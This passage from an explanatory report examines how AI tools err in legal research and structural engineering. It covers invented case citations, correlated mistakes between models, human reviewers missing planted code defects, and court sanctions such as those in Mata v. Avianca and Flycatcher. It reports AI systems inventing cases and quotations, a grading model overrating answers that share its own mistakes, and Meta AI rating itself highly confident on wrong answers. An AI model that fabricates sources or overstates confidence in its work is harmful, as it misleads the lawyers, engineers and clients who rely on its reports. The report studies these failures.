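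The checker also depends on its database. The test included 132 genuine citations that a lookup in CourtListener, a free collection of American court opinions, did not find. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 66 per cent of these as false, and GPT-5 flagged 25 per cent. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) argues more broadly that reported hallucination rates in law depend on how complete the database is. A firm comparing two vendors' error rates should therefore find out which database each used.

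A lookup also fails to catch a real case cited for a point it doesn't support. Demir (2026) reports in *Commit or Abstain?* that a public tracker listed 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 933 of which included this kind of error. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that tests should measure whether a source supports a claim in the relevant jurisdiction, on the relevant date and at the relevant stage of a case. Such tests would be more useful to lawyers than a count of invented cases, but they take much longer to grade.

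### Letting the model decline to answer

A good tool should report when none of the available cases supports an argument. Demir tested whether models do this, using 5,314 passages from American court opinions. Each passage cited a case, and the model had to pick that case's holding (the point the court decided) from several options. For 1,670 passages, Demir replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case, so the right answer was "none of these".

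Six ordinary language models still chose a holding for between 38 and 86 per cent of those passages. Demir also tested four "decision models", which give a probability for each option instead of writing text. The most cautious, Jev, chose a wrong holding 30 per cent of the time. But it declined to answer 26 per cent of the questions that did have a correct holding, while the ordinary models declined less than 8 per cent of them. The test was multiple choice. The ordinary models ran with little or no reasoning and might do better at stronger settings.

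How cautious a tool should be depends on how much worse a wrong citation is than an unnecessary review. Demir scores each setting by this formula, where a lower score is better:

k × wrong citations + unnecessary reviews

Here k is the number of unnecessary reviews that are as bad as one wrong citation. Suppose a cautious setting produces 10 wrong citations and 200 unnecessary reviews, and a bolder one produces 40 wrong citations and 50 unnecessary reviews. The bolder setting is better if k is below 5, and the cautious one if k is above 5. Demir knows of no study that has estimated k for legal research. k is probably much higher for a court filing than for an internal memo.

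### Recomputing a design

Engineers have a safeguard that lawyers lack. They can run an AI model's proposed design through a conventional solver, a program that uses the laws of mechanics to calculate forces and movements, and compare the results with the limits in the building code. The results don't depend on how persuasive the AI model's explanation is, and the same inputs give the same results each time.

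Language models need this help. Dan Reynolds, who leads AI work at the engineering firm Walter P Moore, told ASCE that the firm had tested a model on the Principles and Practice of Engineering exam, which American engineers take for their licence. The model was about 70 per cent accurate, roughly what he would expect from a graduate engineer. ASCE's article does not name the model or describe the questions and scoring, so nobody can repeat the test or compare the result with others. Exam questions also supply the facts needed to answer them, whereas practising engineers often have to find out which facts are missing.

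A more detailed test gave worse results. In *Automating Structural Analysis Across Multiple Software Platforms Using Large Language Models* (2026), researchers asked GPT-5.2 to write the input scripts for 20 structural analysis problems, with ten attempts at each. Its scripts were right 18 per cent of the time for OpenSees, a free analysis program, and never for the commercial programs SAP2000 and ETABS. Some scripts left out points needed to connect the structure. A solver would not fix this, because it analyses the structure described in the script, even if that differs from the real one.

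In *Verification-driven closed-loop multi-agent large language model framework for code-compliant structural design*, Luo, Lin and colleagues (2026) addressed this with three layers of checks. They first compared their solver with known solutions and separate software. Before each calculation, their program checks that the structural model has supports and loads, then shows the user a drawing to confirm. After the calculation, it checks stresses and deflections against the design code. If a beam bends 21 per cent more than the code allows, for example, the program sends the language model that figure and an instruction to make the beam deeper or use stronger material. The loop runs up to ten times.

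Across 44 cases involving beams, trusses and frames, the share of designs that met the code rose from 56.8 to 98.6 per cent, and changing the language model made no detectable difference. But the structures were simple, and the loop is designed to pass the same kind of code checks that define success. The result provides little evidence that designs would meet requirements that the program does not check.

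Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Vibe Building*, tested designs for whole buildings. A language model proposed changes to the structure, and a solver checked whether each design passed. With the best language model, 91 per cent of attempts produced a design that passed. Jiang and colleagues then applied checks that their program had no access to during design. They simulated earthquakes and wind over time and checked the proportions of the beams. Only 36 per cent of that model's attempts passed everything, compared with between 24 and 28 per cent for the other three models.

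Part of this gap should be easy to close, because the program can enforce the beam proportions automatically and Jiang and colleagues had switched that feature off. But the earthquake simulation alone reduced the pass rate to 61 per cent. A firm that relies on a solver therefore has to check which loads and code clauses the solver covers. It also has to check the inputs, because the solver does not verify them.

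### When a second model makes the same mistakes

A cheaper safeguard is to have a second language model review the first one's work, which it can do in seconds for any kind of document. The rate of undetected errors is the product of the two models' small error rates only if the models err independently, and it will be higher if they tend to miss the same errors.

Suppose each check misses 5 per cent of errors. If the misses are independent, the chance that both miss the same error is 5 per cent of 5 per cent, or 0.25 per cent. If they are correlated, the chance is:

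p² + r × p × (1 − p)

Here p is the chance that one check misses an error, and r is the correlation between the two checks' misses, from 0 for none to 1 when both miss exactly the same errors. With p at 0.05 and r at 0.5, about 2.6 per cent of errors get past both checks, more than ten times as many as if the checks were independent. The second check catches roughly half of the errors that the first missed, while the firm expected it to catch 95 per cent of them.

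Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that different models often make the same mistakes. They compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Buying the two best models may therefore protect a firm less than it expects.

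The 60 per cent measures whether the models chose the same wrong answer, not how often they missed the same errors in a review, so it is not the r in the formula. But it helps explain why a reviewing model can be too lenient. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overrated those less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake.

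In engineering, Jiang and colleagues replaced only their solver, using a language model to decide whether to accept each design. Of the designs it accepted, 58 per cent did not comply with the code. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a similar case from that year, in which a Louisiana lawyer used Claude to write a brief. A law clerk found invented quotations in the first draft, and the lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. The judge found seven quotations that were either missing from the decisions cited or misrepresented them, and fined him $1,000.

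A second model can still be useful if it works differently from the first. Demir accepted the best ordinary model's answer only when a decision model chose the same option, which halved the number of wrong citations. A person reviewed the remaining questions. The check is cheap to run and the gain is worthwhile, but a firm should measure the gain on its own work before it reduces human review.

### Whether law accepts any remaining risk

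Courts seem to reject the idea of an acceptable error rate when a lawyer cites an invented case. In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), quoted in Ham's *When AI gets lawyers in trouble* (2026), the California Court of Appeal wrote that no court paper should contain a citation that the responsible lawyer has not "personally read and verified". It fined the lawyer $10,000 despite the suggestion that real cases supported the same arguments.

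Like this rule, the engineering test would require lawyers to check every citation. A lawyer with access to a legal database can confirm in a minute or two that a case exists, and an invented case can mislead the court and damage the client's position, so the effort of checking is never grossly disproportionate to the risk. An invented case is also strong evidence of carelessness, because nobody can have read it. A lawyer who reads a difficult judgment and honestly misunderstands it is in a different position, because Rule 11 requires only a reasonable inquiry.

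Lawyers and courts accept errors more openly when there is too much material to check fully. In large lawsuits, each side may have to search millions of documents for those the other side is entitled to see. In *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* (2012), a federal judge in New York approved the use of software that learns from lawyers' decisions about a sample and then sorts the rest. He accepted that it would miss some documents, because the rules do not require perfection and the cost of a search has to be proportionate to the case. The ABA's advice that lawyers may test an AI tool on a sample of contracts follows similar reasoning.

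So law has a partial counterpart to reasonable practicability, though lawyers do not usually call it that. But it has no published standard for AI-assisted research or advice comparable to the earthquake standard. Clients rarely learn that a firm has accepted, say, one misleading case description in 500, and they have no chance to pay for fewer errors.

### The last 2 per cent

Reynolds accepts that AI tools will get better but doubts that this will make them safe to use alone. He told ASCE that if a model is eventually right 98 per cent of the time, engineers will find it much harder to identify the 2 per cent that is wrong. A long run of correct answers can also produce learned carelessness.

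Supporters of this view reply that with a more accurate tool, fewer errors may get through even if reviewers catch a smaller share of them. If a tool makes an error in 30 per cent of its calculations and an engineer catches nine out of ten, errors remain in 3 per cent. If a better tool is wrong only 2 per cent of the time, the result is safer even if the engineer catches nothing.

The reply is weaker if the first tool was already fairly good. If that tool makes errors in 10 per cent of calculations and the same careful engineer checks them, errors remain in 1 per cent. A tool with an error rate of 2 per cent is then worse if the engineer catches fewer than half of its errors. Experiments are needed to measure how far people's attention falls as errors become rarer. The remaining errors may also be more serious than those developers have removed, and a firm that trusts a tool may start to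 use it for more dangerous work. Reynolds is therefore right that 98 per cent accuracy is no reason to let a tool control a whole design, but it doesn't follow that the better tool is more dangerous for the same task.

### Measuring the remaining risk

Most published tests measure an AI tool on its own, but the risk to a client depends on the errors that remain after every check, including human review. A law firm could take a random sample of finished briefs and have independent lawyers check every citation and every description of a case. An engineering firm could have a separate team reanalyse a sample of sealed designs from the original site data. Both should do the same for work produced without AI, and record how serious each error was, since a missing safety valve matters more than a misspelt party name.

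Firms should also record which errors each safeguard missed. They could plant known errors in test documents and count how often two checks miss the same one, which would measure the correlation that vendors' separate accuracy figures leave out. They also need to count false alarms and refusals, because people will stop using a safeguard that wastes too much of their time. After a vendor changes its model, the firm has to repeat at least part of the test.

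A small sample may contain no errors even when the true error rate is unacceptably high. If a firm checks n randomly chosen items and finds no errors, it can be about 95 per cent confident that the true error rate is below 3/n. Finding no errors in 100 citations shows only that the rate is probably below 3 per cent. To show that it is probably below one in a thousand, the firm would need to check 3,000 and find no errors.

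Sampling of this kind is practical for citations, which large firms produce in great numbers, but not for the worst engineering failures. To show that fewer than one design in a million has a fatal flaw, a firm would need to check three million designs and find none. Engineers would instead have to estimate that risk from how often each safeguard fails and how often several fail together, and the estimate would be only as good as their knowledge of what could go wrong.

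## Do professionals catch the errors AI tools make?

The four views make different assumptions about how often professionals notice an AI tool's errors. Existing professional duties protect clients fairly well if engineers and lawyers catch nearly every error. If they miss a large share, a signature or seal still identifies who is responsible for an error but does much less to prevent it. In experiments so far, people have missed many errors, though how many depends on what finding them required.

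### Three kinds of error

The easiest error to find is a citation to a source that does not exist. A lawyer searches a database for the citation and nothing comes up, or an engineer looks for a clause of the building code and finds that the chapter ends before it. Neither has to understand the argument or the design to notice the error. Arithmetic errors are also easy to find, since anyone who repeats the calculation will find them.

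It takes longer to catch a real source that does not support the claim, because someone has to read it. A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) gave the example of asking a legal research tool whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity as a defence. The tool might answer that the state's courts are split and cite a case as accepting the defence under certain conditions, when the case does not say that. Looking up the citation would confirm that the case exists, which might reassure a hurried lawyer. An engineer would face the same problem if a tool applied a genuine wind-load clause to a tall building when the clause covers only low ones.

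Omissions are even harder to find, because every line on the page may be correct. A brief can leave out a precedent that defeats its argument, and a drainage plan can lack an overflow. Only someone who knows what should be there will notice, as with the safety features missing from the plans in NSPE's Case 24-2.

Gaube and colleagues write that error detection depends on how detectable the errors are, how capable the overseer is and how well the available interventions work. A single catch rate for "human review" therefore means little without a description of the errors.

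Liu and colleagues found more than 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations, and the number was rising each year even though courts had begun to impose sanctions. Some of the people who filed them had no lawyer. Finding an invented case takes so little skill that a lack of skill can't explain these filings, and some people must have skipped a check they could easily have done. We can't calculate a catch rate from the count, because nobody knows how many invented citations lawyers removed before filing.

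### Seventy-one silent defects

Programmers are useful for studying engineering review because researchers can plant a known defect in code and see whether the programmer fixes it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete six short Python programming tasks with a coding agent. Most had intermediate skills, and all were aged 19 to 35.

In two of the tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two others, it had a visible defect that made it fail an automatic check, and a comment explained the problem. In the last two, it had a silent defect, meaning that it passed the check but violated a written requirement or failed in an unusual case. The researchers had told participants that the check covered only basic functions.

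Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results, or 39 per cent. For 34 of the 43 they did not fix, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Most of them checked the code, but their checks could not have found the problem. In one task, the agent had to work out a customer's balance from approved, refunded and cancelled charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the example from the instructions would not expose this, but a test with a $50 charge and a $50 refund would, because the balance should be zero.

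Participants relied on the automatic check alone in only 6 of the 71 cases. In 23 cases they used a generic check, such as rerunning an example or asking the agent to check its own work. In 5 they tested for a plausible problem that was not the real one. In another 5 they ran a test that exposed the defect but did not realise what the result meant.

A lawyer who confirms that every cited case exists, or an engineer who confirms that all the dimensions on a plan add up, could make the same mistake by doing a real check of the wrong thing. A verification record would have shown some extra checking in 65 of the 71 cases, so a firm that looked only for completed records would have been satisfied with nearly all of them.

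More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17 per cent, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced programmers 57 per cent, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. This supports the professions' emphasis on competence in the work itself over familiarity with the tool, but even the advanced group failed to fix more than two in five defects.

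The 39 per cent is not an estimate for licensed professionals. The participants had no licence or client to lose, and one of them said the tasks felt low-stakes. The results also varied by task, from 8 per cent of defects fixed in one to 75 per cent in another, so a different set of defects could have produced a very different average.

In some respects the test was easier than professional work. The instructions listed every requirement, whereas an engineer often has to know what a plan should contain. Two thirds of the tasks also had some defect, which gave participants good reason to be suspicious. People also miss bugs in their colleagues' code, and since nobody in the experiment reviewed code written by a person, it cannot show how many of the misses were due to AI.

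Experienced developers describe similar shortcuts. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft. The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked and mostly reviewed the result. Some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct, or assumed that the agent had done what its plan said. Others were much stricter. One read and approved every line because colleagues who had to connect their own systems to the code relied on that developer to know exactly how it worked. The interviews do not show how many errors either approach lets through.

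These findings apply only partly to structural, civil or mechanical engineering. A structural engineer can recalculate a design with separate software, has a licence to protect and usually has more than a few minutes to check the work. But an engineer can't build a bridge just to see whether it fails, the way a programmer can run code. Engineers probably share the habit of accepting a passed check as proof, since a design can pass every check in a solver that was given the wrong loads.

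### Trials with law students

Several randomised trials have compared law students who used AI with students who did not. These trials provide better evidence about the quality of the finished work than about whether students caught errors.

*Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) reports the first of these trials. According to Legal Futures' *AI helps lawyers complete work quicker, study finds*, 60 students each did four legal tasks. Those with access to GPT-4 worked much faster, but graders who did not know who had used AI found only slight and inconsistent gains in quality.

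In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026) then tested two newer kinds of tool: Vincent AI, which retrieves legal sources before it answers, and o1-preview, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers. The 127 students each did six assignments. When the results first came out, LawNext's *Another new study of legal AI shows some models can significantly improve* (2025) reported that both tools improved the quality of the students' work on four of them. In the published version, the tools raised productivity on five of the six assignments by 50 to 130 per cent.

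The students could correct the tools' output before handing it in, so any invented material in the finished work had got past them. Work done with Vincent AI contained hallucinations at about the same rate as work done without AI, while o1-preview introduced new ones, according to AI World's *Legal AI past the productivity question* (2026). It's unclear how much the students' checking contributed to the Vincent AI result, because the tool may have invented less. To calculate the share of errors students caught, researchers would also need to know how many errors each student saw. The trial's aims were to measure productivity and work quality, according to its registration, Barry's *The Impact of Specialized AI tools for Lawyering Tasks* (2024).

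A more recent trial by four University of Minnesota professors included a task closer to review. About 100 students wrote a legal memo without AI, then had 20 minutes to revise it with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, whose author had commented on a draft of the study. Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* reports that weak memos often improved, but some of the stronger ones got worse.

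This second result is worrying because students who had already written a strong memo handed in a worse one after using AI. The short time limit may partly explain this, and the memos concerned an obscure area of property law that was new to the students. A practising lawyer who knows the field might reject the bad revisions. But lawyers also work to deadlines, and they are particularly likely to want help with law they don't know well.

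### Why people accept wrong answers

Automation bias can make people follow a machine's bad advice, so a lawyer may accept an AI draft's wrong description of a case. It can also make people fail to act because the machine gave no warning, as may happen when an engineer assumes that a plan is complete because the tool flagged no problems.

Automation bias doesn't explain every missed error. A beginner who lacks the knowledge to find a defect would probably miss it whether a person or an AI tool had written the code. Automation bias is a more likely explanation for the five programmers whose tests exposed a defect they didn't notice, because the evidence was on the screen.

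Confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits existing beliefs, makes the problem worse. Someone who has read a convincing summary of a case may look for the sentence that supports the summary and stop reading there.

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested 192 members of the public, which provides a comparison that the trials of lawyers lack. Each person answered four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They first answered alone, then questioned GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, and could change their answer. The researchers had told them that the model was right most of the time but not always. When asked directly beforehand, it had answered three of each person's four questions correctly.

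After talking to the model, participants were right 71 per cent of the time, up from 55 per cent, but the model alone would have scored 75 per cent. Participants reached the right answer on 72 of the 192 questions the model had got wrong, though in 20 of those cases the model had changed its answer by the time they asked. Their overall score implies that they also gave wrong answers to about 100 of the 576 questions the model had got right, so their review introduced more errors than it removed.

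Results from lay people are a better guide to what happens when a reviewer is less reliable on a subject than the tool, as a property lawyer might be when checking a draft about tax. They can't be used to judge how well professionals catch errors in their own field.

Research on other kinds of work also suggests that it matters whether the person or the AI is better at the task. Recchia and colleagues summarise a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), which combined 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses were in decision tasks, and there were gains in tasks that involved creating something. The combination usually beat both when people were better than the AI, but usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

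Most of those experiments predate today's tools, and they may not score everything a professional checks. A lawyer, for example, also checks that the work does what the client wants. But the pattern fits the programmers' results, and it is a problem for the professions. Review adds most when the reviewer is better than the tool at the task, and that will be true of fewer tasks as the tools improve.

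Medicine provides evidence that training does not remove automation bias. Bauer cites a trial by Wang and colleagues (2023) in which 40 clinicians looked for a torn knee ligament on MRI scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5 per cent of the errors they made with AI help. Differences in skill between the clinicians cannot explain this result, because it was a crossover trial, in which every participant works under each condition.

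The figure is a share of errors, so it does not show how often clinicians were wrong or whether the AI made them worse overall. It applies best to judgements professionals make by eye, such as whether a crack in a photographed beam is serious. It is little help in estimating how often invented citations are caught, because lawyers can look up a citation in a database, while clinicians have no similar way to check whether a ligament is torn.

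### Errors that rarely appear

People also miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect and have studied it in searches such as baggage screening. After a long run of harmless bags, people tend to spend less time searching each bag and need stronger evidence before they raise an alarm.

Dissanayake and colleagues found a hint of a similar pattern. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when they had completed one correct task in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and the researchers call the result suggestive. Overall, participants fixed about 40 per cent of silent defects whether or not they had seen a visible failure at any earlier point.

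If alertness fades after a single good result, lawyers would be unlikely to stay alert when using an accurate tool. A tool that gets 2 per cent of its citations wrong will produce, on average, 49 correct citations before each wrong one.

### Remedies that people have tried

The most intuitive remedy is to form a judgement before seeing the AI's answer, but this was not enough by itself in two trials. Recchia and colleagues' participants all recorded their own answer first and still did worse than the model, and the Minnesota students wrote an entire memo before they asked for revisions. Neither trial had a comparison group that skipped this step, so it may still have helped. Dissanayake and colleagues cite experiments in which "cognitive forcing", which makes people think harder about a problem before or while they receive AI advice, reduced their reliance on that advice. Forming a judgement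 first probably works better for people whose first judgement is good.

Recchia and colleagues also tested whether it helps to read arguments for both answers. Half the participants read the model's arguments for each answer before they questioned it. They followed the model's answer less closely and did better on the questions it got wrong. Their overall accuracy was 73 per cent, compared with 69 per cent for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. A lawyer could use the same method by asking a tool to argue that a cited case does not support the brief. This takes little effort, but the lawyer may also doubt some sound citations.

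Researching an AI tool's answers does not necessarily help people catch its errors. In a second study by Recchia and colleagues, participants read long answers from GPT-4 and could check them online. They became more confident in the answers, even the wrong ones, and guidance from the model on how to research its claims gave no overall advantage. Someone who reads a case to check a claim therefore needs to look for evidence that the claim is false, not just for a passage that resembles it.

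Explanations also have a mixed record because they can make a wrong answer more convincing, as Green noted of government algorithms. The tool's confidence is an especially poor guide to what needs checking. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) tested three AI systems on Indian contract law. Meta AI's average self-rated confidence was 9.1 out of 10, but its high-confidence error rate was 31.7 per cent, often because it applied rules the legislature had since amended.

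Feedback looks more promising. Halfway through their experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their first three solutions had done. The share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28 to 51 per cent. They chose better tests and understood the results better, though they did not check more often. Every participant received the feedback, so practice could explain some of the gain. Even so, the gain is large, and a firm could easily copy the method by telling reviewers which errors they missed.

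The Indian study provides weak support for the same conclusion. In its survey of 380 law students, those who had encountered fabricated citations several times rated their own checking at 4.2 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for those who had encountered none. Encountering fabrications may have taught students to check, but students who check more also find more fabrications, so the checking could have come first.

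Planting errors in routine work would give reviewers this feedback regularly and make errors less rare. Airport security software does something similar by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. If the programmers' alertness faded as fast as it seemed to, a firm would have to plant errors often. It would also need a reliable way to remove every planted one before a brief went to court or a drawing to a contractor.

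Checklists ought to help reviewers catch omissions, because they list what should be there. But the programmers had a written list of requirements and still missed most of the defects, so a checklist probably needs to include specific tests. For example, "What happens if a charge is refunded?" is more useful than "Have you checked the calculations?" An engineer's checklist might include "Where does the water go if the main outlet blocks?"

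*Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) describes a tool that flags omissions and unsupported claims in summaries of depositions, which are records of sworn testimony given out of court. The flags give lawyers specific passages to check, but a lawyer who trusts them may stop looking for other errors and miss any the tool didn't flag.

### How many errors survive in 200 citations

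Even a good reviewer can let errors through in a long document. Suppose an AI tool drafts a brief with 200 citations and gets 2 per cent of them wrong, which makes four errors on average. A reviewer who catches 80 per cent of errors will miss 0.8 of them on average. If the errors and the misses are independent, the chance that at least one survives is:

1 − (1 − e × (1 − c))ⁿ

Here n is the number of citations, e is the tool's error rate and c is the share of errors the reviewer catches. In the example, each citation has a 0.4 per cent chance of being wrong and missed by the reviewer, and the chance of at least one such error in 200 citations is about 55 per cent. The table shows the effect of changing each number.

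| Citations | Tool's error rate | Share caught | Average number surviving | Chance that at least one survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2% | 80% | 0.8 | 55% |
| 200 | 2% | 95% | 0.2 | 18% |
| 200 | 2% | 40% | 2.4 | 91% |
| 200 | 0.5% | 80% | 0.2 | 18% |
| 200 | 5% | 80% | 2.0 | 87% |
| 50 | 2% | 80% | 0.2 | 18% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 80% | 4.0 | 98% |

A firm can therefore get the same benefit from a tool that makes a quarter as many errors, a reviewer who misses a quarter as many, or a brief a quarter as long. The reviewer would have to catch 98.7 per cent of errors to cut the chance of a surviving error in the original brief to 5 per cent through review alone.

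The average catch rate can also obscure differences between kinds of error. Suppose two of the four errors are invented cases and two are real cases that don't support the claim. A program that looks up every citation might catch both invented cases. If a lawyer then catches 60 per cent of the misdescribed cases, 0.8 errors remain, as before. But every remaining error is a misdescribed case, so a second lookup would catch none of them. A precedent that the tool left out is not counted, because it is not one of the 200 citations.

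Errors are unlikely to be fully independent. A reviewer might catch every error on a good day and only 60 per cent on a bad one. If half the days are bad, the average is still 80 per cent and 0.8 errors still survive per brief. But all the surviving errors come from bad days, so the chance that a brief has at least one falls to 40 per cent, and the briefs with errors tend to have more of them. A firm could reduce this risk by having someone else review briefs that a tired colleague checked late at night.

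### A trial with practising professionals

To find out how many errors professionals catch, researchers would have to give practising lawyers and licensed engineers AI-drafted work in their own fields, with known errors of all three kinds planted in it. A brief might contain an invented case, a real case cited for the wrong point and an argument that ignores the leading precedent. A set of plans might cite a clause that does not exist, apply a real clause to the wrong type of building and leave out a relief valve.

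The researchers would then vary one thing at a time. Some reviewers would believe a junior colleague had written the draft, which would separate automation bias from the ordinary difficulty of checking someone else's work. Some would see errors in 2 per cent of items and others in 20 per cent, to measure how much attention drops when errors are rare. Others would write down the main authorities or estimate the main loads before reviewing the draft, use a checklist of specific tests, or receive regular feedback on what they had missed.

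The trial should last several months and form part of the participants' normal workload, because people concentrate harder when they know they are being tested at that moment. Participants would agree in advance to receive planted errors without knowing when, and a second team would remove any that remained before the work went out. The researchers would count the errors caught, the false alarms, and the correct passages that reviewers made worse.

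Such a trial need not be large. To distinguish a catch rate of 80 per cent from one of 60 per cent, researchers would need roughly 80 planted errors in each group, or 20 briefs with four errors each. In practice they would need more, because the same person tends to miss similar errors. They would also have to count omissions separately, after experts had agreed on what each document should contain.

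If experienced professionals caught nearly all the planted errors even when these were rare, the case for relying on existing duties would be much stronger. If they caught the invented sources but missed many omissions, firms would do better to automate source checks and have reviewers look for what the draft leaves out. If they did no better with a junior colleague's draft than with the AI's, the weakness would lie in checking finished work in general.

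## Does personal liability make professionals check?

The view that existing duties are enough assumes that professionals check more carefully for errors when they are liable for them. A penalty can only have this effect on someone who thinks the work might contain an error and that somebody might notice it. Courts have punished lawyers for unchecked AI work since 2023, so in law, at least, the assumption can be tested against how professionals have behaved.

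### Heavier penalties

In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had invented, trying to keep an injury claim against an airline from being dismissed. When their opponents and the court questioned the decisions, the lawyers filed copies, which ChatGPT had also written. Judge P. Kevin Castel ordered them and their firm to pay $5,000 and to write to each judge whom ChatGPT had named as an author. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer, notes in his public database of such rulings, *AI Hallucination Cases*, that Castel punished them for standing by the error as well as for making it.

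In *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), the English High Court dealt with two sets of false citations together. It referred the lawyers to their regulators and warned that others could face contempt proceedings or, in the worst cases, prosecution. Five months later, according to Charlotin, a British tribunal referred another lawyer for discipline over one invented case and four misdescribed ones.

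The programmer Simon Willison (2025) wrote in *AI Hallucination Cases*, a blog post about the database, that he had naively assumed the publicity around *Mata* would keep lawyers from making the same mistake.

American courts have since imposed much heavier penalties than $5,000. Vaquill's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026), compiled by a company that sells legal data, describes 19 cases in which courts disciplined lawyers for citing false authorities. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, an Oregon federal court charged $500 for each invented case and $1,000 for each false quotation, a total of $15,500. It also ordered payment of $94,704 of the other side's legal fees and permanently dismissed the client's claims. In 2026, one federal appeals court fined two lawyers $15,000 each, and another suspended two lawyers from practising before it for six months. In Canada, the highest AI-related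 costs order rose from $17,550 to $31,150 within the year, according to Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026).

Some of these judges wrote that earlier penalties had failed. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), an Alabama judge found that reprimands and modest fines had not deterred lawyers, so she removed three from the case and referred them to the state bar. The appeals court that imposed the $15,000 fines wrote that "smaller fines have plainly been inadequate". Liu and colleagues cite an Indiana court that reached the same conclusion in February 2025, and call sanctions "reactive and unevenly applied".

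The best-known cases are not typical. *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents* (Langham, 2026) counts American penalties using Charlotin's database. Courts imposed monetary sanctions in 97 of the 524 cases from 2025 (19 per cent) and made 59 disciplinary referrals. For 2026, up to 27 July, the figures were 58 of 668 cases (9 per cent) and 21 referrals. The most common monetary sanction in both years was between $1,000 and $5,000. These figures fit poorly with Langham's interpretation, that judges have lost patience, although the share of 2026 cases with monetary sanctions will probably rise, because courts often ask for an explanation first and decide on a penalty months later.

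These amounts may be too small to matter to a lawyer who thinks only about money. If checking a brief takes three hours that the lawyer could bill at $300 each, the check costs $900. With a $3,000 penalty for a false citation, skipping the check is cheaper unless the chance of having to pay is above 30 per cent. With a $110,000 penalty, the check is worthwhile even if that chance is only 1 per cent.

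Few lawyers calculate like this, and a sanction can harm them beyond the fine. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) describes T. Michael Morgan, a Florida lawyer whom a Wyoming federal court sanctioned in 2025 over motions that cited eight invented cases. The following year, a Massachusetts judge refused to let him appear in a case there, partly because he had not shown that he had learned from his mistakes.

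Judges also base the penalty partly on how the lawyer behaves after an error is found. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, fined a lawyer $2,500 in *Fletcher v. Experian* (2026) and wrote that she would probably have received less if she had been more forthcoming. This gives lawyers a good reason to admit an error quickly but a weaker reason to check beforehand, since a lawyer who plans to apologise if caught can expect a lighter penalty.

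### Three rounds of AI review

In *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC*, Judge Katherine Polk Failla dealt with a lawyer who kept citing nonexistent cases after repeated warnings. Flycatcher, a toy company, had sued a group of sellers in a New York federal court for trademark infringement and unfair competition. Steven Feldman, who practised alone, represented one of the sellers, Affable Avenue. In June 2025 he asked the court to dismiss the claims against Affable, in a brief that cited 60 cases, 14 of which did not exist.

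Joel MacMull, who represented another defendant, found errors within two days and sent Feldman a list. Feldman replied that he had lost access to a research database and could not verify some citations, and he asked MacMull to check his corrected brief. He also wrote, falsely, that he had already told the court about the problem. MacMull then told the judge.

Failla ordered Feldman to explain why she should not sanction him. In his response, he compared legal writing to the work of scribes in the ancient libraries of Ashurbanipal and attributed a quotation to the *Mata* decision that came from an online article about it. Failla warned him that new technology did not excuse him from verifying his cases. In August, while she was still considering sanctions, he submitted another brief that cited a nonexistent case, although the case he meant to cite was in his own earlier letter to the court.

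At a hearing that month, Feldman testified that he had found cases through Google and then reviewed the brief with AI programs three times. He ran some of the arguments through vLex, a research tool with AI features, then checked the citations with Paxton AI, and then ran the brief through AI again. He admitted that he had not fully checked the citations himself. He could have used the two main legal databases at a bar association library, but he said he did not have time to go. He suggested that the automated checks had introduced the errors. Failla did not believe this, and found that Feldman had generated the citations with AI and never verified them.

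Before ending a case as a sanction, courts in that circuit consider whether the lawyer acted in bad faith, how much the misconduct harmed the other side, whether it formed a pattern, whether the lawyer corrected it, and whether it is likely to recur. According to National Law Review (2026), the pattern was decisive. In February 2026 Failla struck out Affable's filings and entered a default judgment against it, so Affable lost without a decision on its defence. In October she ordered Feldman to pay $38,877.59 to the lawyer who had reported the errors. She had reduced the fees by a tenth, largely because Feldman had limited ability to pay.

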